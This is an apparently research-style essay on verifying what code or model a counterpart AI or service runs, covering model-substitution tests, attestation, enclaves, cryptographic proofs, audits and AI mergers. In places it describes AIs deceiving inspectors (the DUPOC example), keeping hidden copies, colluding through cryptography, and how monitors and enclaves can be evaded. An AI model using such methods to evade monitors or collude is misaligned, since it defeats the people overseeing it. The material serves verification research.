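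In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models altered by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, or by watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It also detected extra training more than half the time, even when the training covered only computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An update on one subject may therefore leave traces in answers about another, which would help an inspector detect it.

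Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024, each supposedly running one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model. The test doesn't show why a service differs, and some of these companies may have made an honest mistake in their settings. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, and states that no company saw the results before publication.

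A dishonest company could try to avoid detection by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this tactic. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the company no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when the quantized copy answered everything, far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported. A company might also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

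Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, but few companies reveal these in full. The customer also needs its own copy of the weights, so the method does not work when the developer keeps them private.

Honest services can fail the tests too. With the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services and to their own copies of the same models, and the answers never matched exactly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test meant to ignore harmless adjustments. The test raised an alarm 78% of the time when the service used a different model and only 8% after a small change in the randomness setting. But it raised an alarm 61% of the time when the service used the same model and changed only the amount of reasoning before each answer. If changes in reasoning were as common as substitutions,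 they would cause about 44% of the alarms produced by these two kinds of change.

*API-TAIL* (2026) aims both to detect occasional substitution and to allow for settings that an honest company might choose. Rare substitution is the hardest to find. If a service uses another model for 5% of its requests, chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that 20 test requests will all go to the right one. An inspector can tolerate this if the choice is random, because its one important request then has only a 5% chance of going to the wrong model, well below the limit of 2/13 in the harsh game. The danger is greater if the company can recognize important requests and divert them.

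Passing a test also doesn't prove that a service will stay the same. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues caution that the services that passed might still switch models later. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) accordingly treats a hosted model as something to test repeatedly over time, although it covers only the model's text output, not its use of tools.

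*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the best evidence of change over time. In September 2025, Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The models gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, one of the four original models was still available under its old name. It still favored these founders, but the effect was about four-fifths as large. The companies' newer models had the same preference to different degrees. An inspector might therefore reasonably expect a broad tendency to survive an update, but not to keep its exact strength. That strength can matter for cooperation, for example when a counterpart keeps its promises only until somebody offers it enough to break them.

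### Who made the changes, and what repeated checks would have found

| Case | Who made the change | Time before it became known | Would repeated checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | An attacker | About a day after the vote | Yes, just before the code took effect |
| postmark-mcp | The developer | About eight days | Yes, by comparing each update with the last version |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone who bypassed xAI's review | A few hours | Only if they were frequent |
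| Hosted models | The company running the model | Usually unknown | Often for a complete swap, rarely for an occasional one |

Changes are much easier to detect from the files than from the answers alone. An inspector with access to the files could have found the harmful line in postmark-mcp in minutes, while customers of a hosted model need hundreds of answers and may still reach the wrong conclusion. A weekly comparison of postmark-mcp would have revealed the change before Koi published its report, but by then the developer could already have received several days of emails. Checking each update before installing it would have prevented the harm.

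These cases do not show how often such changes happen, because they include only changes that somebody discovered. Obvious changes will be overrepresented. If obvious and subtle changes were equally common, and people discovered 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, about 95% of the known cases would be obvious. The short delays before discovery are misleading for the same reason, since a change that nobody has noticed for three years is not on the list.

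Gao and colleagues reported results for all 31 Llama services they tested, so their 11 failures come closer to a rate. But they measured how many services differed from the original model at one time, not how many had changed since a customer approved them. And quantizing a model to save money does not necessarily make a service more likely to betray anyone.

As far as anyone has established, people or companies made the changes in all these cases. None involves an AI that rewrote itself after approval, although agents have drifted through their own updates in laboratory experiments. Cases of self-rewriting may be rare because few companies have used self-modifying agents for long. They may also be harder to notice, because when an agent changes by gradually filling its memory, there is no new version to compare with the old one.

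### Fixed versions and signed updates

The simplest protection against an unwanted update is to "pin" the package, which means telling software to use one exact version until the programmer chooses another. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden line. Pinning would not have helped someone who first installed the package on September 18 and pinned the harmful version. Pinning also delays useful security fixes, so an inspector that insists on it may leave its counterpart easier for others to attack.

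An owner could change the code without changing its version number. A hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, is more reliable because in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. An inspector that recorded the hash when it read the code can check later whether it has received the same file.

Pinning is harder for a model that runs on someone else's computers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that develop models and offer access to them. All nine offered names for particular versions, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the company's published safety tests. Less specific names did not identify a version. Over 19 months, "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten releases. DeepSeek announced these changes, so attentive customers could have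 known about them, but a program that relied on the name alone would not have detected them.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents other companies from identifying versions this way. An inspector that can't obtain the file would still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash. Six of the nine developers also had contract terms that restrict performance testing or could discourage it.

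A pinned model also lasts only as long as the company keeps offering it. Within a year, the companies had retired two of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the company gave less notice than it had promised. An inspector that needs a counterpart to behave the same way for a year could not rely on any of these promises.

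An owner can attach a digital signature to each new version of a program, and a computer can refuse any version without a valid one. This blocks updates from strangers, but it would not have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp, who could have signed the harmful version as easily as the harmless ones. Signatures protect against a harmful update from the owner only if somebody else must also sign. If Grok's software had accepted only prompts signed by two people, one employee could not have changed the prompt alone.

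An auditor who compares each update with the previous version could provide the second signature. Like any second keyholder, the auditor would need to have something to lose by approving a harmful change. The inspector would also need evidence that the counterpart's computer rejects unsigned code. A signed report from the computer's hardware might provide that evidence.

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. Abraham and Bucknall would also require companies to disclose changes to system prompts, tools and the rules that decide which model answers a request. Both proposals would save an inspector from repeating its checks when nothing has changed. But they depend on the company reporting its changes, so they offer little protection against a company that wants to hide one.

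## Technical ways to show what a system is running

An inspector that has read a counterpart's code also needs evidence that the counterpart's computer is running that code and will still be running it when the time comes to act. Hardware makers, cryptographers and AI theorists have proposed several ways to provide this evidence. Most cover only one moment, such as the start of a program or a single calculation, and all still require the inspector to trust somebody or something.

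### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed report from a computer's hardware that tells a distant party which software the computer loaded. Many server processors can already produce one. The exchange has four steps:

1. As the computer loads the program, the hardware computes the program's hash. Engineers call this measuring the program.
2. The inspector sends a random number that it has never used before.
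3. The hardware puts the hash and the number into a report and signs it with a private key inside the chip. A certificate from the chip's maker vouches for the key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and the certificate, looks for its number in the report, and compares the hash with that of the code it read.

The number proves that the hardware signed the report after the inspector asked for it. Without it, an owner could save a genuine report, replace the program and send the old report a month later.

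A computer loads its operating system, a program and perhaps a network's weights one after another. Before each file starts, the hardware updates a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next file).

Software can add to this value but can't set it back without restarting the computer, so one report covers the whole sequence. But the report covers only the files the designers chose to measure. If the owner keeps the counterpart's prompt in a file that isn't measured, changing the prompt doesn't change the report.

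Because the report concerns loading, it can miss later changes even if the hardware signed it a second ago.

| Change after loading | Would a new report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The owner installs a new version and restarts | Yes, because the hash differs |
| The running program downloads and runs more code | Only if something measures that code first |
| The agent adds to its memory | Usually not |
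| An intruder takes over the running program through a flaw | Usually not |

The program can close some of these gaps by blocking later changes or reporting them. If it contains no routine for loading new code, an ordinary update requires a restart and a new measurement. It can also add the hash of each update to the running value before installing it, so that the next report reveals the change. An inspector that has read the update routine can confirm that it records updates this way, or that it accepts only updates that come with a proof. The inspector can also confirm that the routine waits seven days before installing anything, rather than take the owner's word for a timelock. An agent's memory is harder to cover because its hash changes with every task, and a different hash doesn't show whether the change matters.

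Also, the hash is computed from the executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, while the inspector may have read only the source code. The inspector can use a compiler to translate the source into an executable and check that the two executables are the same. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that clean source doesn't guarantee a clean executable, because a sabotaged compiler can add instructions that appear in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's own.

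David Wheeler's reply to Thompson uses a second, independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler should behave as the source prescribes, although its machine instructions will probably differ from the suspect's. It then compiles the same source again. If the suspect was built faithfully from that source, the output of this second compilation matches the suspect bit for bit. Wheeler demonstrated the check on GCC, a widely used compiler.

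When the compiled results match, hidden sabotage could remain only if the second compiler contained it too. The inspector still has to judge whether the source is harmless. For a neural network, training takes the place of compiling, but repeating the training is too expensive for most inspectors and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

### Secure enclaves as commitment devices

An owner could send an honest report of the software a computer is running, receive payment, and then restart the computer with different software before delivering. A secure enclave can remove much of the gain from this switch. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data where the operating system, and usually even the owner, cannot read or alter them.

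When the counterpart's program starts, it creates a pair of keys inside the enclave. The hardware's report includes the public key, and the private key never leaves the enclave. The inspector accepts a message as the counterpart's only if it is signed with the private key, and sends payment to an account that only this key can open. If the owner replaces the program, the new one can't access the key, so it can't sign for the original or collect the money.

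The owner can still prevent delivery by switching the computer off. To guard against this, the inspector could pay through a smart contract that releases the money on delivery and otherwise returns it after a week. If the refund raises S, the inspector's payoff from a betrayal, from −10 to 0, the limit on q rises from 2/13 to 2/3. Such a contract works best for digital goods, because a program can check that the right file has arrived but cannot check the contents of a crate of medicine.

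Schlegel and Sun (2025) study enclaves as commitment devices in *Conditional Recall*. An enclave protects the code while it runs, and its overhead is low. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% for confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper processors.

Schlegel and Sun are mainly interested in committing to forget. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer wants to examine information before paying for it but has no reason to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets other people see that someone has taken it. In their model, a player may take the pill before acting, and then can no longer distinguish some situations that it otherwise could. An AI could do something similar by examining information inside an enclave that deletes the information unless the AI buys it.

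Secure enclaves could make inspections easier to obtain. A company may refuse to show its model's weights because a competitor could copy them. An AI inspector could instead send a copy of itself into an enclave, where the copy would read the weights and release only a verdict. The enclave would then delete the inspector's copy. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let people trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes a similar "negotiation box", in which a trusted delegate from each side bargains without exposing that side's secrets.

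Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that an AI could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it. An enclave can prevent copying of information that enters it only in encrypted form and that nobody else has, but it cannot stop the counterpart's owner from running a second program on another computer.

The inspector also has to trust the chip's maker and design. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from its timing or memory use. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that used inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from current enclaves, including keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about any program.

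Physical attacks matter more to an inspector than to most users of enclaves, because the person with access to the machine is often the counterpart's owner, who is also the person who might secretly change it. Keeping the computer in a third party's building would be safer if that party were independent of the owner. An enclave makes a secret change harder for the owner, but anyone with one stolen key can deceive every inspector that accepts it. Protection that is adequate for a small deal may therefore fail when thousands of deals depend on the same key.

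### Proofs that a particular model produced an output

Cryptography can provide evidence about a calculation without relying on the chip that performed it. The owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the owner's computer produces a proof that those weights give that answer for the stated input. The inspector can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation.

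A method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this is possible. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a computer claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The inspector picks a list r of random zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

If C, the claimed product of two matrices, is wrong, it passes this test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests with different random lists is less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the 20 tests take about 1.5 billion. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks that cover the whole calculation and can keep the weights secret.

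*Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how AIs might use cryptography to cooperate, relies on the fact that anyone can rewrite a mathematical proof so that a reader who checks a few random places will almost certainly notice any error. An AI could therefore prove that it will keep a promise, and others could check the proof quickly even if it were enormous. But nobody can yet find such a proof for the behavior of a large neural network. Proving that a model gave a certain answer is far easier, because the owner only has to follow one calculation.

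Proving a model's calculations is still expensive. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, producing a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. A graphics processor can do the calculation alone in about a second, so the proof takes several hundred times as long. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, each proof costs about 50 cents, which is affordable for one important decision but not for everything a busy agent does. Later systems are faster for some models, but proving every answer from a leading model remains impractical, whereas an enclave adds only a few percent to the running time.

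An owner who has changed the weights since the inspection cannot produce a valid proof for the old commitment. Changing the prompt or memory does not invalidate the proof, because both are part of the input, so the inspector would have to examine the input to notice the change. If the model chooses its words at random, the parties also have to agree in advance on how to draw the random numbers. Otherwise, the owner could keep drawing until the model gave the answer they wanted.

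The proof also arrives with the counterpart's action, which is too late for an inspector that has already paid. A smart contract could hold the payment until it receives both the delivery and a proof that the committed model approved it.

None of this removes behavior that someone hid in the weights before the owner committed to them. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that one AI could let another retrain it in encrypted form, to let the second remove hidden behavior without learning how the first works. The essay presents its ideas as speculative, and computing on encrypted data is very slow.

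### Why it is harder to show that nothing else is running

In a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon points out that even a correct proof about a program does not show that the program is making the decisions. For example, an AI writes DUPOC, a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate, and presents it as its own code. The other AI verifies DUPOC and cooperates, and the first AI then defects. Stiennon suggests closing this gap by using enclaves, checks on the software that starts the computer, proofs about chip designs, and audits of chip factories together.

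A counterpart can prove that it is running a program by producing one result that depends on that program, but to prove that it is running nothing else, it would have to account for every computer it could use, including any the inspector doesn't know about. Keeping keys in an enclave avoids part of this problem, because programs outside the enclave can't sign the promised message or spend the payment. Those programs could still use what the counterpart learned from the deal or attack the inspector in other ways.

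One proposal is to leave the counterpart no spare capacity. Suppose it has 1,000 processors and the agreed program needs 600. The inspector sends enough puzzles, hard to solve but easy to check, to keep the other 400 busy. Late answers would suggest that some processors were doing other work. But if the counterpart can run the agreed program on 480 processors, it can use the 120 it saves for other work and still answer on time. The puzzles also waste computing power and leave the counterpart with nothing in reserve if someone attacks it.

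A bigger weakness is that betrayal may need very little computing, since a program that always defects takes only one line. Occupying the spare processors is more useful against changes that need a lot of computing, such as retraining a large network between inspection and delivery.

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a similar check on memory in 2010, for small devices. The inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data, which leaves no room for old code, and asks for proof that the data is there. The inspector then installs the agreed program. The check works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has and the device cannot get help from another computer. These conditions are reasonable for a sensor but not for an AI with internet access.

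#### Logs and random audits

A counterpart could also keep a log of its inputs, random numbers and outputs. The inspector reruns the agreed code on randomly chosen entries and checks whether the outputs match. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, the owner can't rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones, and an inspector that has kept a recent hash would notice. The rerun has to reproduce the original outputs exactly or within a known tolerance. The mismatches that Cai and colleagues found suggest that this takes careful control of the hardware and settings.

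As in the proposed trial with 300 counterparts, finding no false entries in 300 random checks would put the rate of false entries below 1% with about 95% confidence, however long the log is. That is reassuring about routine work, but the checks would probably miss a single betrayal. If one entry in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. An inspector should therefore always audit the entry for its own transaction. Because the audit comes after the action, it protects the inspector only if somebody can still reverse the transaction or impose a penalty.

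A log also contains only what the owner's system wrote in it. If another program acts, the log has no entry for it, so the inspector needs an independent record of what the counterpart's computers sent out.

#### Watching the exits

Arms control offers a precedent for such a record. For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Neither side had to see everything inside the other's factory, because a missile was too large to leave unnoticed.

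Two rivals could put a similar boundary around a data center. All its communications would pass through optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that copy a light signal without electronics, so neither side would need to trust the other's chips. The inspecting side would keep a computer in the building to record a hash of everything that left. Inspectors could choose any output to audit. A computer in a sealed room would rerun the calculation with the stated model and release only a verdict, keeping the owner's weights and its customers' data private.

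This is still a proposal, and much of the engineering remains to be done. It would show that the audited outputs came from the approved model, provided no other cable or radio link left the building. It would not reveal a program that had produced no output yet. Training is harder to audit than answering questions, because the computers exchange data constantly and an audit may have to repeat a long stretch of work. The visitors would also have to trust their seals and cameras, and their count of the owner's other data centers. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so states might be able to count those chips, but they could not count every ordinary computer that could run a small program.

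*Trustworthy Computing*, an essay about societies of AIs that police one another, combines several of these methods. A gateway program controls a shared pool of computers and starts a new program only after all the members have signed their approval. Each member also has a monitor program that can read its inner workings and watches for changes that break the agreed rules. After a limited number of days, a more capable monitor replaces the current one. A member loses its approved status if it changes itself in a way that its monitor can't understand.

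This covers later modification better than a single inspection does, because the monitors keep reading. Inspectors no longer have to examine every change, but they have to trust the monitors and the gateway. The members also need a watcher to look for AIs on computers outside the shared pool, and the watcher has the same difficulty as any inspector in showing that nothing else is running. According to the essay, a program outside the pool might discover how to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently, and the members might then be unable to stop it even if they used 90% of their own resources to try.

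### Building a new system together

Tim Freeman proposed a way to avoid examining an existing system at all. The counterpart helps to build its own replacement while the inspector watches:

1. The two AIs agree on the source code of a new system.
2. They build it in a place that both can observe, and each checks that it contains the agreed code and nothing else.
3. The counterpart transfers all its resources to the new system.
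4. The counterpart shuts down, and the inspector deals with the new system from then on.

Wei Dai developed the idea into a merger, in which both AIs hand over their resources to one new system and shut down. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares the AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to negotiate, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side hides. Merging avoids some of this, but the new company's managers may pursue their own interests. AIs could avoid that problem by building the new system to pursue an agreed goal. Dai thought that checking a new system during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

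The goal could be a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions:

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the merged system controls both moves. If it weights the two original systems' payoffs equally, mutual cooperation averages 3, one-sided defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1, so it cooperates on both sides. Neither original needs to guard against the other changing its code after the agreement, because neither makes a move anymore.

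The counterpart might promise to transfer its resources and then keep them. The agreed code can ensure that it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose the new system cooperates only if both AIs have handed over control of their moves, and defects on behalf of the one that has if the other has not. If the counterpart keeps its move, it faces a defector and gets at most 1 point instead of 3. In a more general version, if the counterpart fails to transfer, the new system does exactly what the inspector would have done alone, so the inspector risks little by going first. The two could also transfer their resources in small, visible steps, so that neither has ever transferred much more than the other.

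These replies work only for resources that the new system knows about. A counterpart might hand over most of its computers and keep a hidden copy of itself on the rest. Defenders of joint construction can reply that the hidden copy would be weak. If each AI started with 100 units of resources and the counterpart hid 5, the copy would face a new system with 195. But if the copy found a way to use its resources a thousand times more efficiently, a risk raised in *Trustworthy Computing*, the new system's larger share would not protect it. Handing over information also differs from handing over a computer, because the sender can keep a copy. Some assets, such as a legal permit, may be impossible to divide or transfer.

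Even after the counterpart is shut down, a company that owned it could alter the new system if the company kept control of the building or the update keys. The company would have to give up that control in front of the inspector, as the counterpart does. Both sides would also have to trust the chips in the new machine.

The two AIs can learn what code the new system contains by watching its construction, but they may still be unable to predict its behavior if that code is a large neural network. Unlike an ordinary inspector, they can choose a design that is easy to verify. That design might be less capable than the systems it replaces, so each AI would have to decide whether secure cooperation was worth the loss.

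#### Agreeing on what to build

Joint construction can enforce an agreement but doesn't produce one. It supports roughly the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's program games, including many very different bargains. In the example above, the merged system chooses mutual cooperation only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. With w at 0.7, one-sided defection scores highest, at 3.5, so the system gives the first AI 5 points and the second none. The second AI would do better by refusing to merge. Supporters accept that bargaining is a separate problem, and they compare joint construction to a court, which can enforce a contract it didn't write.

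The two AIs may also disagree about facts. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a system that is rational by standard decision theory, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. Suppose each AI has 1 point, and one is 90% sure that a coin will land heads while the other is 90% sure of tails. Each wants to bet its point against the other's, because it expects to have 1.8 points afterward. A merged system that averages their beliefs would treat the coin as fair and have no reason to bet. Both AIs might prefer a system that carries out the bet anyway, although its choices would not follow from any single set of beliefs.

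The power to make binding commitments can even worsen a dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If both do this before either learns of the other's commitment, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down. The AIs can avoid this by building one system together, as long as neither commits itself during the negotiations.

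Dai suggested that a society of AIs might keep merging until only one remained. Minds that can't merge could each adopt a common goal instead, and a trusted third party could check that they had. He noted that this process might stop with two groups left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

An AI that has handed over everything also has no remedy if the new system turns out to be faulty, so AIs might prefer to keep some independent power, much as countries do, even if it makes cooperation less efficient. They could still use joint construction for a single deal by building a small program together and giving it only the payment and the goods. Both AIs would continue to exist and could change their own code, and each would risk only what it had put in.
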